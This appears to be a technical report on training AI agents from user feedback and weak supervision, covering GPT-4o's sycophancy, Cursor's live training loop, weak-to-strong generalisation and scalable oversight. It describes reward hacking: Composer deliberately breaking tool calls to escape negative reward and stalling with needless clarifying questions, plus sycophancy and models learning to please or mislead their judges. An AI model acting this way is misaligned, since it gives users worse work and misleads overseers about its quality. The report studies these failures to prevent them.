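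OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

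OpenAI doesn't say how it weighted its rewards, but an invented example shows how adding a reward can have this effect even when the original one stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs reward 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Han and colleagues found a milder effect at Meta, where putting more weight on hearts meant less of the training effort went to helpfulness.

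The update looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such tests, and the same clicks were part of the reward. A gate that uses the same signal as the reward will pass whatever that signal scores too highly. The same caution applies to Han and colleagues' proposal to use P[Love] as a gate. They would combine it with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

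After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, and offer some users an early test phase. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which may be difficult to do directly. In Slingshot's simulations, selecting replies by the user's predicted chance of returning improved predicted retention less than half as much as selecting them by the combination of signals. One reply has so little effect on whether someone comes back next week that the prediction hardly differs between candidates.

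### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Chat users react mainly to the reply itself, but a developer can also run the code. Even so, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), most coding agents learn from user feedback only when their makers extract signals from old logs for a later round of training. Cursor is an exception. Jackson and colleagues report that it can release an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours.

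Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, and runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If Cursor finds no significant regression, it releases the new version to users and the next cycle begins.

Because the cycle is short, the training data comes from the version Cursor is updating, or one close to it. Older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues measured the benefit of newer data by training one model on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts gave 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth.

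In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor found that agent edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response delay fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Part of the reward comes from the agent's edits, so the rise in retained edits may partly be a result of optimising for that measure. The figures are encouraging, but they do not establish that the code was better.

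### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. The model learned to send a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could inflate the score. Suppose an agent gets 100 requests and scores +1 for each good edit and −1 for each bad one. It succeeds on 90 per cent of the 70 easy requests and 20 per cent of the 30 hard ones. If it attempts everything, it gains 56 points on the easy requests and loses 18 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.38. If it breaks its tool calls on the hard requests, those examples drop out of the data and the average rises to 56/70 = 0.80, even though developers get six fewer good edits.

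Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. With each one scored at −1, the trick now lowers the average to (56 − 30)/100 = 0.26, so the agent scores higher by attempting the task.

The other problem was harder to notice. Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The invoice example at the start created the same incentive. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share. It has not published the new formula.

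At Meta, by contrast, users seldom rewarded clarifying questions, and the chatbots trained on hearts asked fewer of them. A team therefore cannot assume that training on user feedback will lead to the right number of questions. It could have experts mark a sample of requests as clear or ambiguous, then track how often each new version asks a question in each group. If questions increase only on the ambiguous requests, the change is probably an improvement.

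### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack can help developers find a flaw in the training. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were too easy to hack to be optimised directly.

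The difference between the products explains part of this disagreement. If a function crashes, the developer will revert it no matter how politely the agent presented it. Someone chatting with a fictional character has no similar way to test a reply, and may only have wanted a pleasant one. User signals should be more trustworthy when the user can check the result quickly and has a reason to do so.

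Cursor's own examples give its claim only limited support, though. When the model made a broken tool call, the developer could see that her request had failed, but Cursor's software discarded the example, so her reaction never reached the training data. Cursor discovered the problem with clarifying questions because it was monitoring the rate of edits. In both cases the model exploited the way the company turned users' behaviour into a reward, and unforgiving users are little protection against that.

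Jackson and colleagues also qualify their argument, writing that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is true by definition, but the hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Meta and OpenAI had the same problem. At Meta, hearts went up while helpfulness went down, and at OpenAI, the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in the A/B test seemed to like it.

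Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Feedback that quick will usually miss the December invoice bug or the leaky encryption routine from the earlier examples, but a simulated task can test for both. Simulated tests are better for finding faults that users cannot see, while live feedback is better for finding problems that test designers rarely think of, such as an agent that rewrites more of a file than the developer wanted.

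None of these companies reports training one copy of an agent on live feedback and another on simulated tasks, then having independent experts judge the results. Until someone does, it is safer to treat live feedback as one reward among several. The team should record what happened after every request, including those that failed or produced no edit, and should base the release decision on measures that the reward does not use.

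### Learning from what users write back

A heart or a kept edit reduces an interaction to a single number, but a typed reply often contains more information. A developer who writes "you should have checked the file first" is saying both that the answer was bad and what to do differently.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes two signals from users' replies to an agent. The first is an evaluation of the agent's action. A judging model reads the action and the user's next message and votes several times, each time giving +1, −1 or 0, and the majority vote becomes the reward. A user who repeats a request is probably dissatisfied, so the judge can score a turn even if the user gives no explicit rating.

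The other signal is directive. The judge decides whether the message contains a useful correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each word fragment if it had seen the hint. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, so the agent learns to check the file first without being told.

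Suppose the model gave a 10 per cent probability to the fragment that begins a file check, and the hint raises this to 50 per cent. The difference in log probability is ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. In the experiments with personal agents, the method caps this difference at 1, so one odd hint cannot cause a very large update. It also uses only the four fragments to which the model already gave the highest probability at each position.

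The choice of hint makes a large difference. When the judge produces several hints, the method picks the one that changes the model's most likely fragments least. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, agents with well-chosen hints learned users' preferences in about 12.5 sessions on average. With randomly chosen hints they needed 16.1, slightly more than the 15.8 they needed with the evaluative signal alone.

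The main experiment used a smaller model and three imaginary users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, the combined method needed 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for the evaluative signal alone and 29.7 for the directive signal alone. The directive signal is detailed but often unavailable, because many replies contain no correction.

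When each user had a separate model, the combined method needed 15.0 sessions. Mem0, which stores users' preferences as text and doesn't change the model's weights, needed 15.1. So for a single user, keeping notes worked about as well as training, and people can read and delete notes. Wang and colleagues point out that notes take up space in every later prompt, which is a real drawback over a long period.

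These results show that the method can pick up a stated preference quickly. They are much weaker evidence about real users, because another language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated all three users. The simulated preferences were simple, consistent and defined by surface features. The teaching assistant, for instance, was satisfied with any grading of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher with phrases such as "well done!". An agent could meet both standards with padded grading and undeserved praise. The student wanted to hide their use of AI, and a school that provided the agent might not want it to help with that, so an agent that learned this preference perfectly could still depart from the intended goal.

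### Turning comments into measures

Written comments can also help a team decide what to measure. In *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026), a person reads through what an agent did and writes a short comment. A language model then splits the comment into points and links each one to the behaviour it refers to. For example, one user of a travel-planning agent praised its consistent itinerary but complained that the agent froze in the last few minutes. This comment gives one positive point about planning and one negative point about responsiveness.

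Another model groups similar points from many comments into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A judging model then scores new runs on each metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. Removing the examples reduced the metrics' coverage by up to 30 per cent in one setting.

Coverage is the share of people's points that the scored metrics also capture. Redundancy is the share of the judge's findings that no person mentioned. In one example, a web agent looked for a recipe. People made two points about it and the judge found four traits, only one of which matched a human point, so coverage was 50 per cent and redundancy 75 per cent. The method searches for a set of metrics with nearly the highest coverage and the lowest redundancy. The best sets covered 88 per cent of people's points about web agents but only 60 per cent of their points about simulated social conversations,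 so the metrics can still miss much of the feedback.

High redundancy is not always a fault, because a person writing one short comment will leave things out, and the extra findings may be correct. Zhu and colleagues asked people to check samples of the judge's scores, and the checkers agreed with 92 per cent of the scores on average, though this does not show that the behaviour being scored matters to users.

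The researchers then used the metrics to improve an agent that plays Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. People commented on only six of the 40 tasks. Before each of three stages, they commented on 18 runs, three per task, which took under an hour and a half at less than five minutes per run. The comments produced five metrics in the first stage, five more in the second and one in the third. A language model then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on these metrics, and the model's weights stayed the same.

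The agent's success rate across all 40 tasks rose by more than 20 per cent, although the process never used success as a target. The agent learned to account for the edge of the map when forming rules, and later to build winning conditions and rules that changed which object it controlled. Because 34 of the tasks were not used for the comments or the prompt changes, most of the gain probably reflects skills that carry over to new puzzles.

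So few comments can be enough because each one identifies a specific behaviour, whereas a heart doesn't show why the user reacted. The comparison with Meta's million messages is not quite fair, however, because the annotators were among the paper's authors, watched complete runs and had instructions to name specific good and bad behaviours. Ordinary users may be less patient and less precise. Their comments did yield useful metrics for a set of collaborative agents, and nine of these metrics matched five categories of failure that experts had identified, but Zhu and colleagues did not use them to improve an agent.

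The metrics are also proxy rewards, and an agent can over-optimise them. In the third stage, the Baba-Is-AI agent began to overthink, and its success rate dipped. The researchers could see this because they measured the success rate without optimising for it.

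## Training a model that is more capable than its supervisor

If a team trains an agent on the approvals of a developer who knows no cryptography, the agent may learn to write code that merely looks secure to her. But a large model's pre-training data usually includes a lot about cryptography, so her approvals might steer it towards code that is secure, even in cases she would misjudge. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

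The usual experiment comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, so that they knew the right answers and could repeat the test cheaply. They train the small model on half of a dataset with true answers, and it then labels the other half. A much larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Another copy of the large model trains on true answers, to show what it can do with full supervision. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

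PGR = (student − supervisor) / (fully supervised model − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 78 per cent and the fully supervised model 90 per cent, PGR is 18/30 = 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and a worse one has a negative PGR. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If full supervision reached only 62 per cent, one extra point for the student would add 0.5. Nobody can calculate PGR without true answers, so a team can measure it only on tasks that someone is able to check. (Anthropic's automated researchers, in the section on agents that train models, also worked on this problem.)

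### Which errors a student corrects

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe and gets 300 wrong. If the errors are random, about 70 per cent of any large group of similar safe programs are still labelled "safe", and a student that learns the most common label for each kind of program gets all of them right. But if the supervisor wrongly rejects 300 safe programs because they use recursion, a student that can recognise recursion can fit the labels perfectly and repeat all 300 errors. The labels are 70 per cent accurate in both cases, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

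Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations on SciQ, a set of science questions. The student improved little on its labels when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, which allowed the student to reproduce every error. It did much better than its labels when the researchers instead flipped true labels at random to give the same error rate. In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest questions. Students learned this error much faster than the errors of a real small model, which suggests that they may also quickly learn human raters' bias towards long answers.

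### Results on three kinds of task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. The language tasks were 22 yes-or-no classification datasets. The chess task was to find the best move, and the reward-modelling task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
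|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

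The poor result on reward modelling matters most for this report because the methods it covers depend on a model of human preferences. On chess, some large students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning, because bad labels had hidden an ability the model already had.

In the chess experiments, the smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes. Taking several small steps instead of one large one worked because students recovered a larger share of the performance gap when it was small. The same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

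Students also got worse if they trained too long. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have given a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, but finding the peak required the true answers.

Even so, the weak labels improved the student's internal representation of the task. The researchers froze the student's weights and trained a simple classifier on its activations, using true answers as labels. On a subset of the language tasks, this classifier was right 72 per cent of the time with the original model and 78 per cent after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true answers reached 82 per cent.

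### The confidence loss

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. At each step the training target is a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30 per cent chance that an answer is correct, and the student gives 80 per cent. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the largest value in the experiments, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the supervisor what the task is.

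The same arithmetic applies when the student is wrong. If the supervisor correctly gives 10 per cent and the student gives 80 per cent, the target is 77.5 per cent, so the supervisor can hardly correct the mistake. The method therefore suits students much more capable than their supervisors, and Burns and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also relies on knowing roughly how many answers should be positive, because it sets the rounding threshold to split each batch in half. That proportion can be estimated for yes-or-no questions but not for writing code.

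### How similar examples correct wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) separates two effects. A student may correct its supervisor's wrong labels, and it may do well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled. In the paper's example, the supervisor is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

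A student that only counts words can fit this rule exactly by giving all its weight to those two words. It then repeats every error and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. A student that starts from a pre-trained representation of meaning tends to treat paraphrases alike. If a negative review contains "incredible" ("an incredible waste of time"), many of its paraphrases are labeled correctly, so copying the wrong label would make the student misjudge some of them.

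The theory turns this into a condition called expansion. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right. Its paraphrases must include a large enough share of the wrongly labelled reviews. With an expansion value c of 0.85, a set holding 40 per cent of the correctly labelled reviews must have paraphrases among at least 34 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student also gives paraphrases the same answer, it gets those right too. For a student that always does so, and that fits the labels well enough, the guarantee is

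true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + a × (1 − 1.5c)

where a is the supervisor's error rate. The theory assumes that the supervisor is wrong on fewer than half of the labelled examples in each class. A more general version allows a student that treats most paraphrases alike, under a stricter form of expansion.

In an experiment on IMDb film reviews, the rule mislabelled 11 per cent of the negative reviews it covered. The student disagreed with the rule's labels 12 per cent of the time and the expansion value c was about 0.85, so the formula limits the student's error to 12 − 3 = 9 per cent. A tighter version limits it to 5 per cent, and the student's error was 4 per cent in the worst of five runs. The rule mislabelled 33 per cent of the positive reviews it covered, and c was only about 0.50. The formula's limit was then 37 per cent, so it did not guarantee any improvement, and the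 student did slightly worse than the rule, at 35 per cent. On the reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was 16 per cent for negative reviews and 29 per cent for positive ones, much better than guessing. The values of c come from a search that may miss the worst set of reviews, so the true values could be lower.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Burns and colleagues had noticed that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where the model predicts a number and the error is the average squared difference. Under their assumptions,

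student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in wording and both deserve a score of 5. The supervisor gives one a 7 and the other a 4, for an average squared error of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. A student that ignores wording has to give both the same score, and 5.5 fits the labels best. Its average squared disagreement with the supervisor is 2.25, and its own average squared error is 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. If the supervisor had given both a 7, the student would also have given both a 7, with no disagreement and no gain, because the student learns any systematic error it can represent.

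The proof assumes that the student finds the best fit to the labels within a convex set of functions, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if training changes only the last linear layer of a network. It must also contain the true answer. If wording did matter in the example and the supervisor's 7 and 4 were correct, the same student would still answer 5.5 and disagree by 2.25, but all of that disagreement would be its own error. A team that sees only the labels cannot tell these cases apart, so disagreement is evidence of a gain only if there is independent reason to think the student can represent the right answer. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only come close to the true answer, with an extra error term that grows with the remaining distance.

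*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

Disagreement between the student and the supervisor also sets an upper limit on the gain. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) shows that for classification, the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. If training cuts the disagreement to a quarter, the largest possible gain halves. Ordinary training reduces this disagreement, so a student that fits the labels too closely loses its advantage, which is consistent with the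 fall in accuracy during OpenAI's longer runs. The student also comes to share the supervisor's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so an overconfident supervisor tends to produce an overconfident student.

### Pre-training and systematic bias

These results assume that the student is already capable. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where that capability comes from, using a simplified mathematical model in which the true concept is a direction in a high-dimensional space. In this model, a student that starts from a random direction fails to learn a hard concept even from true answers, but pre-training can place it close enough to the true direction to learn from flawed ones.

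Near the truth, training pulls the student closer with a strength of at least μ times its distance from the truth, while the supervisor's bias can pull it away with a strength of up to φ. Progress is guaranteed only until the student is within φ/μ of the truth, which is 0.2 when μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1. More labels from the same supervisor do not change this distance, but halving the bias reduces it to 0.1. The student therefore improves quickly at first and then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias.

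The same group tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but those from later checkpoints began to succeed fairly abruptly. A team relying on weak labels in a specialised field should therefore check how much the model learned about that field during pre-training.

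### Using only some of the weak labels

If a student model already knows an answer, a weak supervisor's label can only do harm. To limit this harm, Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5 to 20 per cent of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only about 60 per cent accurate, but not once they reached 70 to 80 per cent.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead choose each label according to whether the student, the stronger model, is likely to know the answer. They first record which questions the student gets right on a different dataset with true answers, then train it to predict this from the question alone. On the new task, if the predicted chance of being right is above 80 per cent, the student's own answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the method keeps the supervisor's label, mixed with a small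 contribution from the labels of similar questions.

The table compares PGR for Qwen-14B, a student with 14 billion parameters, under two supervisors. SciQ has science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests common sense.

| Supervisor and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
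| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective labels did best in every row, though they often left much of the gap to the fully supervised model. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, the student reached 68.6 per cent, 21 points below the fully supervised model. The confidence loss can also do harm, and in that row it left the student below its own supervisor. The comparison somewhat favours the selective method, because it had true answers from another dataset. A team can often obtain such answers for easier or related tasks, but if the model is confident but wrong on the harder ones, its mistakes become training labels.

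### Transferring what a small model learned

A stronger model can also learn from how training changed a weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, by Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), starts with reinforcement learning on a small model, where each attempt takes little compute. Using ordinary on-policy distillation to pass on what the small model learned would also copy its limits. In that method, the large model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each word fragment towards those of the small model.

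Direct-OPD compares the small model after training with itself before training. The reward for a word fragment is ln(probability after training / probability before training). DPO derives its implied reward from the same kind of log ratio. A KL penalty keeps the large model near its starting point.

Suppose that partway through a solution a model can either check its working or go straight to the answer. Training raised the small model's probability of checking from 10 to 30 per cent. The large model already checks 40 per cent of the time, so imitating the small model would lower that to 30. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, Direct-OPD instead multiplies the large model's probability of checking by 3 and its probability of not checking by 0.7/0.9. Rescaling the two results so that they add up to 1 gives a 72 per cent probability of checking.

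The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 28.5 to 51.3 per cent.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

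The second and third students were already better than the small model. Imitating the small model lowered R1-Distill-7B's score from 56.7 to about 50, while transferring the change raised it to 63.1. Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors. Feng and colleagues report that their method also beat training the 7-billion-parameter model directly for the same number of reinforcement-learning steps.

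AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the individual gains are uncertain, but they all go in the same direction. The larger limitation is that the small model learned from a program that checked its answers, not from weak human labels. If its reward had favoured long or flattering answers, the same calculation would have passed that preference on to the larger model.

### Helping the supervisor judge

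The methods described so far take the supervisor's judgement as fixed. Developers can also use models to improve that judgement, which researchers call scalable oversight. In critique, a model looks for flaws in an output and shows them to the person judging it. In debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and the person decides which has the better case. Task decomposition splits a job into parts small enough for the person to check.

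Suppose the developer reviews encryption routines alone, approving 80 per cent of the leaky ones and rejecting 5 per cent of the sound ones. Her J, the measure of signal quality from earlier, is 1 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.15. She then gets help from a critic that finds the leak in 60 per cent of the leaky routines, and she accepts its finding 90 per cent of the time. The critic also raises a false alarm on 30 per cent of the sound routines, and a third of these alarms convince her. When the critic finds nothing, she judges as before. With this help, she approves 38 per cent of the leaky routines and rejects 13.5 per cent of the sound ones, so J rises to about 0.49. But if false alarms were as frequent and as convincing as real findings, she would reject 56 per cent of the sound routines and J would fall to 0.06, lower than when she worked alone, so critique works only if she can tell real flaws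 from invented ones.

Debate is meant to make that easier by narrowing a large question to a small one. If one copy of the model claims that a routine is secure, another can point to a line that writes the key to a log file, and the developer can check that line without knowing cryptography. The hope is that a false claim has a weak point that an equally capable opponent can expose. Debate fails when the evidence takes expertise to follow, or when an opponent can invent doubts faster than the developer can settle them. A model rewarded for convincing a judge may also learn to mislead her, which the section on reward hacking discusses.

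Errors compound when a developer splits a review into parts. If she has a 98 per cent chance of judging each of 20 parts correctly, and her errors are independent, she has only a 67 per cent chance of getting all of them right (0.98²⁰). She can also miss a flaw in how the parts fit together, even if each part looks fine.

Burns and colleagues point out that these methods exploit some structure in the task, such as an answer being easier to check than to produce. Weak-to-strong training needs no such structure, but the model must already represent the concept that the labels point to. The two approaches can be combined, since better judgements make better labels. For example, a small model could judge debates between two copies of a strong one, and the strong model could then train on its verdicts. If the small model's unaided accuracy remains the baseline, any rise in PGR measures how much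 the debates added.

### Labels from the model's own consistency

A third option is to use no supervisor at all. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, an earlier paper by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2023), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A small classifier reads the model's internal activations for each statement and gives a probability that it is true. Training minimises

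(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalises contradictory answers and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. The calculation uses no human labels, so errors in human labelling can't affect it.

But 0.1 and 0.9 are penalized as much as 0.9 and 0.1, so the method does not identify which end of its scale means "true". A few reliable labels can settle that. The harder problem is that properties other than truth can also be consistent. For example, a classifier that predicts what most people would say also gives opposite answers to opposite statements. Rewarding consistency can also fail to help. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers rewarded student models for giving the same answer to rephrased questions and found no improvement on the language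 tasks they tried.

### Can a small model stand in for a person?

Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments with small models or simple rules as supervisors, and Burns and colleagues caution that human errors may be easier to imitate. Pre-training text is full of people's opinions and mistakes, but it contains little about how GPT-2 would misclassify a science question. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors in their experiments, but this may only mean that the students had never learned to predict small models. A future model might predict its human raters very well.

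To test the extreme case, they added a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own. This made the supervisor's answer trivial to copy, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. The situation is similar when a model can infer from a conversation what the user believes, as sycophantic models appear to do, even though human raters don't state their answer in the question.

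The other doubt is that pre-training already contains human answers. The large model has probably read discussions of the same science questions, so the labels only have to bring out something that people wrote down. Skills beyond human level would have no such examples. One experiment addressed this doubt by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for newer vision models that had learned from images without category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time. One student reached 60.7 per cent, compared with 63.7 under full supervision, and a stronger one reached 64.2, compared with 74.9. These are PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42, so the effect does not depend on having seen the answers. But people can easily recognise the categories in this test, so it cannot show that labels would bring out abilities that no person has.

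Most of these students only had to label examples correctly, which is different from choosing actions. The researchers did not train a policy against the resulting reward models, and a reward model with a PGR of 0.8 could still have flaws that a policy would find. The researchers also assume that the pre-trained model has no long-term goals of its own that would lead it to behave well only during training.

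A more direct test would use human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils supervise a strong model, and others have proposed pairing non-experts with experts who can check the result. A company could train one copy of its coding agent on approvals from developers who know no cryptography and another on approvals from cryptographers, then have other cryptographers judge new code from both. If the first copy's remaining mistakes are mostly ones that non-experts approve, it has learned to satisfy its supervisors, and a higher average score would not make it safe to use for encryption.

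## Designing a loop that improves an agent with little human input

A self-improvement loop is meant to get more out of a few human judgements by having the system repeatedly produce its own training material. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines such a loop as one that runs without continuing human annotation or correction and in which each round builds on the last. People still choose the goal, the tasks and the checks, and a mistake in these few choices affects everything that follows.

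Most of these loops follow the steps given at the start of the report, with a source of tasks and a regular human check added. The judge is whatever program, model or person scores the outputs. Each round runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of tasks from the source.
2. Have the current version attempt each task several times.
3. Score the attempts. Keep those that pass, or pair the best with the worst.
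4. Use the results to change the weights or the scaffold, which gives a candidate version.
5. Test the candidate at the gate, then adopt, store or discard it. (A later section covers gates.)
6. Have people check a sample of the tasks, scores and changes, and repair any faults before the next round.

### Four design choices

Training tasks collected from people resemble the work users want done, but they are expensive and a loop can run out of them. Tasks generated from real codebases are plentiful and come with automatic checks, though they may contain unintended shortcuts. A model that writes its own tasks can match them to its current ability, but nothing guarantees they are useful.

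Answer keys and test suites can judge an agent's results consistently and with little computation, but they cover only what a program can check. A reward model can score open-ended work, but the agent may learn to exploit it. If the agent judges its own work, its judging may improve along with its answers, but it may also approve the mistakes it tends to make. People can judge things no program can, but they are far too slow to score every attempt.

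**What the loop updates.** According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), updating the weights is slower but gives more stable gains across tasks, while changing the scaffold is faster and easier to reverse. But a new scaffold cannot give the model knowledge it lacks and cannot look up.

People can take part in the loop by writing the criteria, labeling outputs, auditing the judge or approving new versions. Leaving them out has long been difficult. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber observed in 1987 (cited by Ren and colleagues) that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

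### Fine-tuning on answers that pass a check

Google DeepMind's ReST-EM is an early and simple example. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied it to PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. The researchers then used the solutions that matched an answer key or passed test cases for fine-tuning.

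The method kept at most ten solutions per problem. Without the cap, an easy problem that the model solves in 30 of 32 attempts would supply 15 times as many training examples as a hard one it solves in 2. The cap reduces this ratio to five.

Each round fine-tuned the original pre-trained model instead of continuing from the previous round's version. The two approaches scored about the same on APPS, but starting over did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark not used in training. Starting over limits drift because only the selected solutions carry over from one round to the next.

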